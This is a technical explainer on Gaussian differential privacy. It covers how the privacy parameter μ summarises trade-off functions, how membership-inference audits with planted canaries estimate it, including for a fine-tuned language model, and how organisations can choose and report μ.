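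Gomez and colleagues calculated the exact trade-off function and found that a Gaussian curve with μ = 2.702 fits it very closely. A close fit is expected, because the program adds nearly normal noise and doesn't sample. Their calculation took a few seconds on a laptop, while the custom code of Su and colleagues took more than nine hours on 96 virtual processors.

A mechanism can fit a single μ well and still give a weak guarantee. With μ = 2.70, an attacker who knows everyone else's record could identify up to 65% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and the advantage could reach 82%. Dong and colleagues described μ = 3 as "basically non-private". An attacker who used only the block-level tables would learn much less, but the noisy results for all eight levels concern the same people, so their privacy losses add up. The figures also assume that neighbouring datasets differ by adding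 or removing a person. Replacing a person can lower one count in a table and raise another, so μ could be as high as 3.8 with the same noise.

The Bureau had calculated its guarantee with concentrated DP. It asked whether the noise gave more privacy than that calculation showed, and Su and colleagues found that it did. At the state level, ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ fell from 7.79 to 6.57 with no change to the data. The Bureau could instead have reduced the noise variance by 15% to 25% at each level and kept the same ε at δ = 10⁻¹¹. At smaller δ, the reduced noise would give slightly less privacy than the published guarantee, because the two privacy profiles cross.

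### Randomised response

A single μ describes *randomised response* poorly. This mechanism answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1, the answer is truthful 73% of the time and the smallest valid μ is 1.23. Gomez and colleagues give a regret of 0.058, which matches ε = 1.

The Gaussian curve for this μ touches the trade-off function at the function's corner, where both error rates are 26.9%, and lies below it on either side, so μ overstates the risk there. The overstatement is greatest at low false positive rates, because the likelihood ratio of a yes-or-no answer never exceeds e, while that of Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

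| FPR | True highest TPR | Highest TPR implied by μ = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 26.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 3.2% |

Here ε describes the mechanism exactly, so there is no reason to replace it with μ. But if a survey has hundreds of such questions, each with a small ε, the combined trade-off function approaches a Gaussian curve and μ becomes the better summary.

### Mechanisms with no finite μ

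Under Liu and colleagues' test, a mechanism has a finite μ only if ε²/(−2 ln δ(ε)) approaches a finite limit as ε grows. Several older algorithms set their noise with a rule of the form σ = A√(ln(B/δ))/ε. With A = 2, B = 1 and σ = 2, the rule gives δ = exp(−ε²), so the ratio is 1/2 and a finite μ exists. That μ must be at least √(1/2), or about 0.71.

Passing the test doesn't mean μ is small. For Laplace noise with ε = 2, the limit is zero, but the smallest valid μ is 1.80.

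A single μ is a bad description of a mechanism that can fail completely. Suppose a program is 0.5-GDP except for a one-in-a-billion chance of publishing the whole dataset. Its δ never falls below one in a billion, however large ε is, so no finite μ is valid. Reporting μ = ∞ would hide the fact that the program nearly always works well. Reporting μ = 0.5 together with the probability of failure is more informative.

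A numerical check that stops at a large ε may miss very little. Liu and colleagues considered a mechanism whose δ stays within the 6-GDP profile for every ε up to 100. Whatever its δ at larger ε, the mechanism is at least as safe as a 6-GDP mechanism that fails completely with probability around 10⁻⁴³. To remove this gap, they limit the output to a fixed range and add Laplace noise with a scale of 1/100 of the range's width. For a clinic count limited to values from 0 to 200, the scale would be 2, which is more noise than the count had originally.

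*Smooth sensitivity* can fail the test for a different reason. It scales the noise to how much one record could change the statistic near the actual dataset, instead of in the worst case. The amount of noise may then differ between neighbouring datasets, which can help an attacker tell them apart. Suppose the clinic added normal noise with a standard deviation of 2.1 if the record was present and 2 if it was absent. Very high and very low outputs would both be more likely under the wider distribution, and the privacy loss would grow with the square of the output. δ would then fall roughly in proportion to exp(−9.8ε). For large ε, this is slower than the exp(−ε²/(2μ²)) rate that any finite μ implies, so no finite μ would be valid.

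Some versions of smooth sensitivity use other noise and satisfy pure DP, which gives a finite μ. But according to Gomez and colleagues, researchers have analysed the method only in terms of pure DP or (ε, δ) pairs, and its exact trade-off function is an open question.

The same is true of *propose-test-release*, which proposes a limit on how much one record can change the statistic, runs a private test of whether the data are safely within that limit, and publishes an answer only if they pass. Because the test is noisy, data that violate the limit occasionally pass, and the noise added to the answer is then too small. The usual analysis covers this with a δ above zero. Such an (ε, δ) guarantee cannot establish a finite μ, though a more detailed analysis might.

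### Report-noisy-max

*Report-noisy-max* adds noise to each option's score and publishes only which option has the highest noisy score. PATE, a training method, uses it to label examples by a vote among many separately trained models. Each option's probability of winning depends on all the scores, and nobody has found a general formula for the trade-off function, although the exponential mechanism is a well-understood special case.

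A valid μ may still be easy to find. If the noise is normal, publishing all the noisy scores would be a Gaussian mechanism, and picking the winner is post-processing, so the μ for the full list also covers the winner. That μ may be much too high because it doesn't account for the other scores being kept secret, and we can't calculate the regret without the exact curve.

For mechanisms that μ fits badly or not at all, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the trade-off function or the value of ρ, along with the usual ε at a fixed δ.

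### One number or the whole curve?

The whole curve is always at least as accurate as a summary, which is a strong reason to publish it. Readers can use it to calculate the risk at any FPR and to check whether two mechanisms' curves cross. Kaissis and colleagues compared training runs that all satisfied ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001 but had different noise, sampling rates and numbers of steps. Switching from one run to another could reduce the attacker's error by up to 0.12, a difference that the shared ε and δ don't show. The riskiest choices were large sampling rates and many steps, which practitioners currently favour because they improve model accuracy.

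But a curve is hard to use as a limit, because two curves may cross, and then neither is stricter than the other everywhere. By contrast, if a regulator requires μ to be at most 1, a mechanism with μ = 0.8 clearly complies.

Tran and colleagues found that using curves as privacy budgets can also fail when an analyst chooses each new query after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose software stops the analysis when the combined trade-off function of the queries so far would fall below a fixed limit. Two possible second queries have curves that cross, so one is easier to attack at low FPRs and the other at high FPRs. Either query would keep the total within the limit if the analyst had fixed it in advance. But if the first answer determines the choice, the analyst may happen to run whichever query helps the attacker more after that answer, and the attacker can then do better than the limit allows.

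Gaussian curves never cross, so this can't happen with μ. Software can add up the squares of the μ's and stop answering queries before the total exceeds the budget, even if the analyst chooses each query based on earlier answers.

Unlike an ε, which has no clear meaning without its δ, μ is a valid limit whatever its regret is. The regret only shows how much lower the true risk might be. This difference answers the objection, raised by some critics, that reporting μ with its regret only replaces one pair of numbers with another. Gomez and colleagues see μ as most useful to regulators, and accept that researchers who work with badly fitting mechanisms will sometimes need the full curve. An accountant produces the curve anyway, so a developer can report μ and publish the curve as a data file.

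### Is GDP only asymptotic?

The definition of GDP applies to any number of steps. The clinic's count, for example, is exactly 0.5-GDP after a single release. Only some ways of calculating μ depend on the limit of infinitely many steps.

The confusion comes from early work on DP-SGD, which used the central limit theorem to estimate μ. Gopi and colleagues showed that such estimates can understate the privacy loss, and the simulations by Tran and colleagues had the same problem at a sampling rate of 10%. As Kulynych points out, the more recent proposal to report μ does not rely on that theorem. It takes μ from an accountant's trade-off function for the actual number of steps. If the run is short or the noise is low, this μ may be much higher than necessary, but it won't be too low at any FPR that the accountant resolves. Readers should therefore check whether a trained model's μ came from an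 accountant or from the central limit theorem.

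## How close do real attacks and audits come to the limit?

Attackers who use all the access that differential privacy assumes can come very close to the limit. When Ganev and colleagues attacked two synthetic data programs with a theoretical μ of 0.45, they reached 0.43. Attackers with ordinary access usually do much worse. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues trained image classifiers with ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001, which corresponds to a μ of about 1.67. Their strongest attack using only the finished models showed an ε of about 1.6, or a μ of 0.41.

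### Auditing the clinic's count

In an *audit*, someone runs an attack many times under controlled conditions and counts its errors. The result is an *empirical μ*:

empirical μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR).

This is the limit on the TPR solved for μ, so it gives the smallest μ that would allow the attack's error rates.

Suppose an auditor runs the clinic's software 1,000 times on each of two datasets, one with 100 diagnoses and one with 101. The auditor guesses "present" whenever the published count is above 100.5, a cut-off chosen in advance. The auditor guesses "present" 409 times on the smaller dataset, an FPR of 40.9%, and 602 times on the larger one, a TPR of 60.2%. The empirical μ is 0.259 + 0.230 = 0.49.

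This figure is a *point estimate*, and chance could easily have made it 0.44 or 0.55, so a point estimate slightly above the claimed 0.5 would not show that the software is faulty. The auditor needs a *lower bound* to show that, meaning a value that the true μ exceeds with a stated confidence.

The usual method puts an upper confidence limit on each error rate. With 97.5% confidence each, the FPR is at most 44.0% and the FNR is at most 42.9%, so the TPR is at least 57.1%. Putting these limits into the formula gives 0.179 + 0.151 = 0.33, so μ is at least 0.33 with 95% confidence. This is consistent with the claim of 0.5.

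More runs narrow the gap. With the same error rates, 10,000 runs on each dataset would give a lower bound of 0.44, and 100,000 runs would give 0.47. If a bug had raised the true μ to 0.55, an audit with 10,000 runs on each dataset would detect it only about half the time. That many runs takes little compute for a count but a lot for a neural network.

### Why assuming a Gaussian curve tightens an audit

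The lower bound on μ holds for any mechanism, because μ-GDP limits every attack at every FPR. The assumption of a Gaussian curve matters when an auditor converts the result to ε at a small δ or uses it to predict error rates at other cut-offs.

Without that assumption, the auditor has only the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ and its mirror image. For the clinic's 1,000 runs, these give a lower bound on ε of only 0.27 at δ = 0.00001. If the auditor knows the noise is normal, the lower bound of 0.33 on μ converts to a lower bound of 1.25 on ε, compared with the true value of 1.99.

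Even with unlimited runs, an auditor using the inequalities at this cut-off could not show an ε above 0.40. To get close to 1.99, the auditor would have to move the cut-off to about 108.5, which the count exceeds in only about nine of every 100,000 runs with the record. With a Gaussian curve, the auditor can work out how likely rare outcomes are from common ones. In a test by Nasr and colleagues, an audit based on the Gaussian curve was tight after 1,000 observations, while one based on ε and δ needed 100 million.

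If the true trade-off curve is not Gaussian, converting an audited μ to ε can make a correct program appear to violate its privacy guarantee. A mechanism that answers a yes-or-no question truthfully 73.1% of the time satisfies pure DP with ε = 1. An audit would correctly find a μ of 1.23, but converting that to ε at δ = 0.00001 gives 5.6.

Assuming a Gaussian curve can also make the risk look too low. If the clinic includes each patient in its count with probability 10%, the best attack's empirical μ rises as the FPR falls. An auditor who measured μ at an FPR of 10% and relied on this assumption would underestimate how well an attacker can make rare, confident accusations. For mechanisms that sample, Nasr and colleagues therefore calculated the trade-off function numerically.

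### Auditing a training run

Nasr and colleagues applied this method to model training. They used a *canary*, an example planted in the training data so the auditor can look for traces of it. Their strongest canary was an artificial gradient equal to the clipping norm in one coordinate and zero in all others. Few other gradients have much effect on that coordinate.

The auditor computes the noisy gradient sum at every step, once with the canary and once without it, and measures how far each sum extends in the canary's direction. Each step produces a pair of observations, so two training runs are enough, whereas earlier audits needed thousands. The auditor estimates the privacy loss of a single step and composes it over the whole run.

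For one classifier with a claimed ε of 8, this approach gave a lower bound of 5.80, or 7.09 with a Bayesian method that makes slightly different assumptions. The older formula gave 3.63 and 5.07. The newer bounds correspond to a μ of about 1.3 and 1.5, compared with 1.67 for the claimed ε. An earlier audit on the same kind of images had found an ε below 1, and had come close to the limit only by training on an empty dataset. Nasr and colleagues showed that ordinary training data can be nearly as revealing.

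They also planted bugs to see which methods would catch them. In one test, the stated ε for a step was 1.27, but the code added too little noise. The Gaussian method detected the error when the true ε was 1.57, while the older methods missed it even at 2.17. But because the canary is in every batch, the audit tests the clipping and the noise but not the random sampling, so it would probably miss a bug in how the software selects batches.

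### Audits with one training run

Even two training runs may be too many for a large model. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit with only one run. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and can skip the rest.

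The auditor counts correct guesses from a single run instead of errors over repeated runs. If training is 0.5-GDP, each guess is right at most 59.9% of the time, so an auditor who guesses about all of 1,000 canaries will get at most 599 right on average. The guesses may be correlated because all the canaries affect the same model, so the proof has to hold for any correlation.

Steinke and colleagues used a formula based on ε and δ. *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri) keeps the same experiment but calculates the probability of getting that many correct guesses from a whole trade-off function, such as a Gaussian curve. This raises the lower bound without more training.

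Reducing each score to a guess still discards information, so *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. Each score is the sum of how far the noisy gradients extend in the canary's direction over the whole run, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. The method fits one normal distribution to the scores of included canaries and another to those of excluded ones, then calculates ε from the most conservative pair of distributions consistent with the data. For a training run with ε = 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for the method of Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri and 3.3 for the original.

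The higher bound depends on Agrawal and colleagues' model of training, in which the canary's gradient always has the full clipped length and the other examples contribute nothing in its direction. An artificial gradient guarantees the first condition, and their experiments supported the second. The method requires access to every noisy gradient, so it suits developers better than outside auditors.

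*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes an audit that needs no special training run, so coin tosses no longer decide which examples the model is trained on. An auditor then has to rule out other explanations for a successful attack. For instance, if the training examples are all older than the comparison examples, an attack may succeed by detecting age rather than membership.

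### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results

Many auditors try every cut-off and report the highest lower bound, which favours cut-offs that did well by luck. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by simulating audits of a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. With μ = 2 and 10,000 runs in each group, the bound from the best cut-off exceeded it in 19.4% of audits, so a regulator using this method could wrongly accuse almost one correct program in five.

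More runs do not solve the problem, since the error rate in that simulation was only 1.8% with 100 runs in each group. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that choosing the cut-off on the same data is technically invalid. They also pointed out that every cut-off gives the same μ for a Gaussian curve, but this is true only of the exact error rates, and measured rates vary by chance.

An auditor can avoid the bias by fixing the cut-off in advance or choosing it on separate data. The auditor can also divide the runs into five parts, choose a cut-off on each part in turn, test it on the other four and use a higher confidence level for each test. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated several earlier audits and compared the published method with the best valid alternative. The table gives their average lower bounds for training with a claimed ε of 8.

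| Audit design | Lower bound on ε, published method | Lower bound on ε, valid method |
|---|---|---|
| One run, formula based on ε and δ | 3.57 | 3.09 |
| One run, Gaussian curve | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| Every step visible, Nasr and colleagues | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Only the final model visible, artificial gradients at every step | 7.11 | 6.60 |

The correction matters most when the guarantee is strong. At a claimed ε of 1, the bound from Nasr and colleagues' method fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are conservative. Their bounds exceeded the true μ in fewer than 0.5% of the simulated audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. The original figures may therefore still be good estimates of the privacy loss, but they are not 95% lower bounds.

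### Synthetic data from MST and AIM

Ganev and colleagues audited two programs, MST and AIM, which add noise to tables of counts and then generate artificial records that match the noisy tables. Earlier audits had found no measurable privacy loss in these programs at ε = 1.

Ganev and colleagues gave the attacker the easiest possible case. One dataset had ten identical records with the values 0, 0 and 0, and the other had the same ten plus one record with the values 1, 1 and 1. They trained 5,000 models on each dataset and let the attacker see both the synthetic records and the noisy counts. They used 4,000 of the 10,000 models to train the attacker's classifier, 2,000 to choose its cut-off and the other 4,000 to measure its error rates, which avoids the selection bias of choosing and testing a cut-off on the same models.

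The resulting lower bound was 0.43, compared with a theoretical μ of 0.45. With about 2,000 test models in each group, chance alone shifts an estimate by about 0.04, so the difference is too small to show that the theoretical bound is loose. Attackers who saw only the synthetic records did about as well in a version of the test with more detailed tables.

The choice of cut-off explains why earlier audits found nothing. When Ganev and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest estimated μ on the validation data, the lower bound on the test data fell to zero. Such cut-offs often depend on a few extreme results. Choosing the cut-off with the largest difference between TPR and FPR was much more stable.

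The audit covers only the noisy counts, because the choice of tables was fixed in advance. The 0.43 is a 90% Bayesian bound, so its error rate may differ from that of a conventional confidence limit.

### Planted emails in a language model

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) used empirical μ to measure memorisation in language models, mostly ones trained without differential privacy. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on emails from the energy company Enron. They prepared 6,000 short texts of each type, added 3,000 to the training data and kept the other 3,000 for comparison. The attack measures how much fine-tuning increased the probability the model assigns to a text.

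With 3,000 texts in each group, even a perfect attack can't prove that its error rates are zero. Mitchell and colleagues add half an error to each count, which gives a perfect attack rates of 0.5/3,001 and limits the empirical μ to 7.17. The attack reached this ceiling for texts that a language model had written at a temperature of 2, planted ten times each. (Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are.)

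They then tested whether it is safer to keep the model private and publish only synthetic emails it writes. The attacker fine-tunes a second model on 100,000 of these emails and runs the same test on it. The table shows the results by type of planted text.

| Planted text | Empirical μ, 10 copies | TPR at 1% FPR, 10 copies | Empirical μ, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated at temperature 3 | 2.52 | 24% | 0.26 |
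| Generated at temperature 2 | 2.50 | 33% | 0.36 |
| Generated at temperature 1 | 2.23 | 18% | 0.48 |
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 1.87 | 17% | 0.70 |
| Real opening, generated ending | 2.04 | 17% | 0.39 |
| Real Enron emails | 1.45 | 12% | Not tested |
| Random tokens | 0.61 | 2.4% | Not tested |

Publishing only synthetic emails helps, but an attacker can still learn a good deal. Unusual texts are the easiest to detect when the training data contains ten copies of them, but with three copies, more ordinary texts are easier to detect. Completely random text is hard for the model to learn. Ten copies of a text count as a group of ten records, so these results overstate the risk to an email that appears once.

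These values are point estimates at the most favourable cut-off and do not describe the whole curve. In the top row, a Gaussian curve with μ = 2.52 would have a TPR of 58% at an FPR of 1%, but the attack reached only 24%, which corresponds to a μ of 1.63. Chance alone can also produce an empirical μ of 0.1 or more with this method.

Mitchell and colleagues also trained a smaller model with very little noise (a noise multiplier of 1/256) and planted each canary once. The theoretical μ is about 13,000 if every step might use the target, and 572 if each example is used in five steps, which is about the average. Both values are too large to limit an attack in practice. But the empirical μ for real emails and the other older types of canary stayed below 1.35, the level at which an attack can have a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%. Only the canaries generated by a language model exceeded that level.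 An auditor who used the older types could have concluded that this training was reasonably private.

### Finding bugs without an attack

Statistical audits can show that a program violates its privacy guarantee, but not which line of code is responsible. Cebere and colleagues, who found 13 violations in tests of 12 libraries, therefore examined what happens inside the programs as they run. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records every noisy value it produces. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, replacing each new noisy value with the recorded one.

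Everything the program computes from the noisy values should now be identical in both runs. If anything differs, the program has used the private data somewhere it shouldn't. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise-adding step. If the clinic's software declares a sensitivity of 1 but its totals differ by 5, a single pair of runs shows the error and where it is.

This check produces no empirical μ, and it works only if the developer can change the code and picks a pair of datasets that triggers the bug. It also assumes that the noise-adding functions are correct. If a developer does not trust one of these functions, Cebere and colleagues run a statistical audit on that function alone, which needs far fewer runs than an audit of the whole program.

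### Why ordinary attacks fall short

The limit assumes an attacker who knows every other record. Suppose instead that the attacker does not know the status of 20 other patients at the clinic, each of whom has the diagnosis with probability 50%. The number of these patients with the diagnosis has a variance of 5. Adding the noise variance of 4 gives 9, so the standard deviation rises from 2 to 3 and the effective μ falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) formalises this idea by calculating a second, smaller ε for a practical attacker against the same Gaussian noise.

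Most records also have less influence than the worst case. A patient without the diagnosis does not change the clinic's count. In model training, clipping shortens long gradients but does not lengthen short ones, so an example whose gradients are a tenth of the clipping norm has a μ of roughly a tenth of the reported value. Nasr and colleagues found that planted images revealed less towards the end of training, and that the lower bound from the first 250 steps was higher than the bound from all 2,500.

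Most attackers see only the finished model, but the theory assumes they see every noisy step. To test this case, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a planted image and 1,000 without it. At a claimed ε of 8, the audit's lower bound on ε was about 1.6 for their most accurate type of classifier and much lower for the others. For models trained on random images and labels, the audit detected no leakage.

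Hiding the training steps is not a dependable defence, though. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also audited only finished models, but they started training from deliberately chosen weights. Dorseuil and colleagues reanalysed that audit and found a valid lower bound on ε of 8.06, against a claimed value of 10. The large gap between claimed and audited ε in ordinary training therefore depends partly on the starting weights.

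### What a low empirical μ shows

A low empirical μ shows only that one attack, with a certain kind of access, did badly on the records the auditor chose. A better attack may still succeed, and several of the audits above gave much higher values once someone found one. For MST and AIM, the result rose from zero to 0.43 with no change to the guarantee. On the synthetic Enron emails generated at temperature 3, an older attack based on pairs of adjacent words reached an empirical μ of 0.18, while the new attack reached 2.52.

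A high lower bound is much stronger evidence than a low one. If a valid 95% lower bound on μ is 0.7 and the developer claims 0.5, the code, the proof or an assumption is probably wrong, even if the attack is artificial. No audit result can confirm the claim in the same way. A low lower bound is still useful for comparing two models under the same attack, or for judging a model whose theoretical μ is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

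### A guarantee against weaker attackers

*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) defines privacy against an attacker weaker than the worst case. This attacker knows the population that the records come from, but not the records themselves, and cannot insert any. The target is drawn at random from the same population. A mechanism has μ-Gaussian membership inference privacy, or μ-GMIP, if this attacker's error rates, averaged over possible targets, are no better than those on the Gaussian curve for μ.

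Every μ-GDP mechanism is also μ-GMIP, but not every μ-GMIP mechanism is μ-GDP, because under GMIP the other records can serve as noise. If a training step publishes the average of n gradients with d coordinates each, and adds no noise, the step's μ is roughly √(d/n) for a typical example. With 650 coordinates and a batch of 2,600, this is about 0.5. For a model that classified small photographs, Leemann and colleagues calculated that training needed no added noise for any μ above 0.86. Their models trained to satisfy GMIP were usually more accurate than models trained to satisfy GDP with the same μ.

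The objection is that this definition gives up what makes differential privacy dependable, a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker already knows. Suppose a clinic with 1,000 patients publishes the exact number who have a diagnosis that affects 10% of the population. Across random groups of 1,000 patients, the count has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so μ is about 0.1 against an attacker who knows only the population rate, even for a patient with the diagnosis. But an attacker who knows the status of the other 999 patients learns the last one's with certainty. If the clinic publishes the exact count again after one new patient joins, anyone can subtract the old count from the new one to learn whether the newcomer has the diagnosis.

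Averaging over targets can also hide the people most at risk. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual gradient can shift the average gradient enough to reveal that its record was used, and they compare such cases to the rare events that δ permits. But this risk falls on the same person every time, whereas the noise in a Gaussian mechanism protects everyone.

Leemann and colleagues recommend GMIP only where outsiders cannot tamper with the data, such as hospital records that a few trusted staff can access. This condition keeps outsiders from planting records, but it does not limit what an attacker may later learn about the other patients. A developer who trains with noise can calculate a GDP value for the worst case and a GMIP value for a typical record and an attacker with ordinary knowledge.

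## How should a value of μ be chosen and reported?

An organisation can choose μ by setting a limit on an attacker's success and then calculating the noise needed to meet it. To limit an attacker's advantage to 10%, for example, the clinic needs a μ of about 0.25, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 4 to its count. Researchers have also published rules of thumb for μ, but these depend on which attacks the researchers consider important. The organisation also has to report what the guarantee covers, because the same μ can apply to one hospital visit or to a patient's whole history.

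### From a risk target to an amount of noise

A μ-GDP release limits the advantage to 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. Setting this to 10% and solving for μ gives

μ = 2Φ⁻¹(0.55) = 0.25.

For one release computed from the full data, the noise multiplier is z = 1/μ, or about 4. The clinic's published count would then be within about 8 of the true count 95% of the time.

The clinic might worry more about an attacker who makes few accusations but is usually right. Suppose it decides that an attacker with an FPR of 0.1% may identify at most 1% of members. Then

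μ = Φ⁻¹(0.01) − Φ⁻¹(0.001) = 0.76,

and z is about 1.3.

| Target | Largest μ | z | Highest advantage | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of at most 10% | 0.25 | 4.0 | 10% | 0.23% |
| TPR of at most 1% at 0.1% FPR | 0.76 | 1.3 | 30% | 1% |

The two targets restrict different parts of the attacker's curve. The advantage is greatest for an attacker who guesses "present" about half the time, with an FPR of 45% and a TPR of 55% when μ is 0.25. The other target concerns an attacker who wrongly accuses only one non-member in a thousand. Which target is stricter depends on the limits chosen. If the clinic lowered the limit on the second attacker's TPR from 1% to 0.2%, that target would require a μ of 0.21, below the 0.25 for the advantage target. A clinic that wants to meet both targets needs the smaller μ.

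European data protection rules give some reason to prefer a limit at a low FPR. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) discusses draft guidelines on anonymisation that the European Data Protection Board published in July 2026. Under the draft, data are anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every individual, and an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. An attack with a low advantage can still identify one person confidently. Someone still has to choose the numerical limit, because "insignificant" is not a number.

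The clinic divides μ² among several releases as before. Four counts with a total μ of 0.25 each need noise with a standard deviation of 8. For a model trained on random batches, the developer can try different noise levels and check each one with an accountant. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of this kind that takes about a minute for 10,000 training steps. It checks the target against the exact trade-off function, so it doesn't add unnecessary noise when a Gaussian curve fits badly.

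### How much noise this saves

Developers usually choose ε and δ first, then work out what the pair implies about attacks. This can require far more noise than choosing μ directly to meet the same target. With δ = 0.00001, a single (ε, δ) pair limits the advantage to 10% only if ε is at most 0.20. To satisfy that pair, the clinic would need a noise standard deviation of about 16 instead of 4. For the target of 1% TPR at 0.1% FPR, the pair has an ε of 2.30 and the noise standard deviation rises only from 1.31 to 1.76, because the bound from a single pair is closer to the Gaussian curve at low FPRs.

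Kulynych and colleagues simulated model training with 10,000 steps and a sampling rate of 0.1%. Setting the noise directly from an advantage target reduced it by a factor of up to 3.5, and setting it from a target for the TPR at a fixed FPR reduced it by a factor of up to two. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of text, the direct method raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points for the same limit on the TPR. For a table of education levels with 16 categories, with the TPR limited to 25% at an FPR of 10%, the direct method reduced the average error from about three miscounted people to one.

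The direct method adds less noise, so it gives people less protection than the usual method would. The limit that the organisation can promise stays the same.

Setting noise directly from an advantage target can also let an attacker correctly identify more members at a low FPR. Suppose a developer wants to limit the advantage to 50%. Under the usual method, the pair has ε = 1.10, which also limits the TPR to 30% at an FPR of 10%. If the developer sets normal noise directly from the advantage, μ is 1.35 and the TPR at that FPR can reach 53%. For some other mechanisms, it could reach 60%. Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the TPR at a low FPR instead. They leave open what the limit should be and whether a conventional 5% significance level would be compatible with data protection law.

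### Labels for values of μ

Dong and colleagues call a μ of 0.5 reasonably private and 1 borderline, and write that at 6 or more "almost nothing is being promised". They did not base these labels on the harm an attack might cause or the number of people in the data. The labels are useful for a quick judgment, but a hospital releasing HIV diagnoses and a shop releasing coffee sales could reasonably want different values of μ.

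### Translating an accepted ε into μ

Many organisations already have a view on acceptable values of ε, so Kulynych and Honkela looked for the μ that carries the same risk as pure differential privacy with a given ε. They matched the risk in three ways, because the two trade-off functions have different shapes and there is no single equivalent μ. The examples below use ε = 1.

**Multiplicative advantage.** Pure DP with ε = 1 keeps the ratio TPR/FPR at or below e, or 2.72. No μ above zero does this at every FPR, so we have to choose an FPR at which the ratios should match. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is 0.272%, and

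μ = Φ⁻¹(0.00272) − Φ⁻¹(0.001) = −2.78 + 3.09 = 0.31.

An attacker with a lower false positive rate (FPR) than the one chosen can exceed the ratio, so choosing the FPR means deciding which attackers are too selective to worry about.

**Precision at a fixed recall.** When members and non-members are equally common, pure DP with ε = 1 limits precision to 73%. If the attacker identifies 0.1% of members, this precision corresponds to an FPR of 0.1%/e, or 0.037%, and

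μ = Φ⁻¹(0.001) − Φ⁻¹(0.00037) = −3.09 + 3.38 = 0.29.

Choosing μ here means deciding how many people an attacker may identify as members of the dataset with greater confidence. A recall of 0.1% is one person in a clinic of 1,000 patients, but 1,000 people in a dataset of a million.

The **privacy profile** method finds the μ whose ε is 1 at a chosen δ. For δ = 0.00001, the numerical search gives μ = 0.27. Choosing δ means judging how much excess probability to ignore. Developers usually make δ small to rule out a complete failure of privacy, but μ-GDP already rules that out, so this reason doesn't help them choose δ for the conversion.

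Based on these results, Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious rule for general use and suggest ε/3 where low-probability events can be ignored. For ε = 1, a μ of 0.2 keeps TPR/FPR below e down to an FPR of about one in a million, while a μ of 0.33 does so only down to about one in 500.

| Way of matching ε = 1 | μ | σ for the clinic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious rule, ε/5 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
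| Privacy profile at δ = 0.00001 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| Precision at 0.1% recall | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| Multiplicative advantage at 0.1% FPR | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Rule that ignores rare events, ε/3 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Highest advantage | 1.23 | 0.81 |

The last row gives the μ that allows the same advantage as pure DP with ε = 1, which is 46%. It is not one of Kulynych and Honkela's mappings. The difference between 0.20 and 1.23 comes entirely from what we decide to match. If the clinic currently uses Laplace noise with ε = 1, its noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. Switching to normal noise under the cautious rule would raise the standard deviation to 5, which is hard to justify if the clinic mainly worries about attackers who guess about everyone.

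These rules translate a policy and do not convert a mechanism's privacy guarantee into μ. If we know only that a mechanism satisfies pure DP with ε = 1, the μ to report is still 1.23, not 0.2.

The rules also carry over any disagreement about ε. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of privacy labels, experts suggested values from 0.001 to 20. Five of them considered 4 or less common or ideal, and one said anything above 10 was basically no privacy. An ε of 4 becomes a μ of 0.8 under the cautious rule and 1.33 under the other, so the two results fall on either side of the value Dong and colleagues call borderline. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) criticises the choice of ε in practice as "seemingly arbitrary", and a μ calculated from an arbitrary ε is equally arbitrary. An organisation that can state a risk target directly has a better reason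 for its choice of μ.

### What a complete report contains

A value of μ is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it protects and how the developer calculated it. The table shows what to report with μ, using as examples the clinic's count and the CIFAR-10 image classifier that Gomez and colleagues analysed.

| What to state | Clinic's count | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| μ and its source | 0.5, from noise and sensitivity | 1.57, from a numerical accountant |
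| Neighbouring relation | Add, remove or replace a record | Add or remove a record |
| Unit protected | One patient | One image |
| Sampling | None | Poisson, at a rate of 0.328 |
| Noise and length | σ = 2, one release | z = 9.4, 2,000 steps |
| Fit | Exact | Regret of about 0.001 |
| Other uses of the same data | None | Not included, since μ covers one training run |

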